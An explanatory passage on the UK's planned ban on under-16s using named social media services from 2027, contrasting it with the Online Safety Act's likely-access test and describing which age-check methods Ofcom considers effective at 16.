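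### How a fixed minimum age differs

The UK government plans to ban under-16s from some social media services from spring 2027. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says the ban will follow Australia's model, which covers platforms such as Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. For 16- and 17-year-olds, livestreaming and contact with strangers will be off by default.

Under a likely-access test, children's presence on a service is a reason to protect them, and the provider can generally decide how. Under the planned ban, the government chooses which services are covered, and those services must exclude under-16s even if they are safe for everyone or don't have a "significant number" of under-16 users. If a 15-year-old is using a banned service, its age check has failed.

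A legal minimum age also differs from one that a company sets in its terms, which younger children often ignore. Ofcom told the government that it would need a clearer legal basis to make companies enforce their own minimum ages with highly effective checks.

Enforcing a minimum age of 16 is harder than enforcing one of 18. Ofcom considers seven methods capable of being highly effective at 18, but only four at 16: photo ID matching, bank records, digital identity services and facial estimation. The other three, credit card, mobile network and email-based checks, don't work at 16 because they only show that someone is an adult. All four remaining methods need photo ID at some point, according to Stanciuc, so teenagers without photo ID would have to get it.

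Many adults will also have to prove their age. The government hopes to spare others by relying on existing evidence, such as a linked credit card or an account that has been open for more than 16 years.

A fixed minimum age avoids arguments about how many children count as "significant", but a ban on named services won't automatically cover the next one that children adopt. If a 14-year-old loses Snapchat, she will presumably also lose its chatbot, My AI, but she could still open a standalone chatbot. A likely-access test could apply to that chatbot without anyone adding it to a list, provided the law covers that type of service.

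The Online Safety Act's existing duties will continue alongside the ban. If a 15-year-old gets past an age check on a platform covered by the ban, the provider must still protect her from harmful content. But the provider will have less reason to design anything for users her age if the law bars them from the platform.
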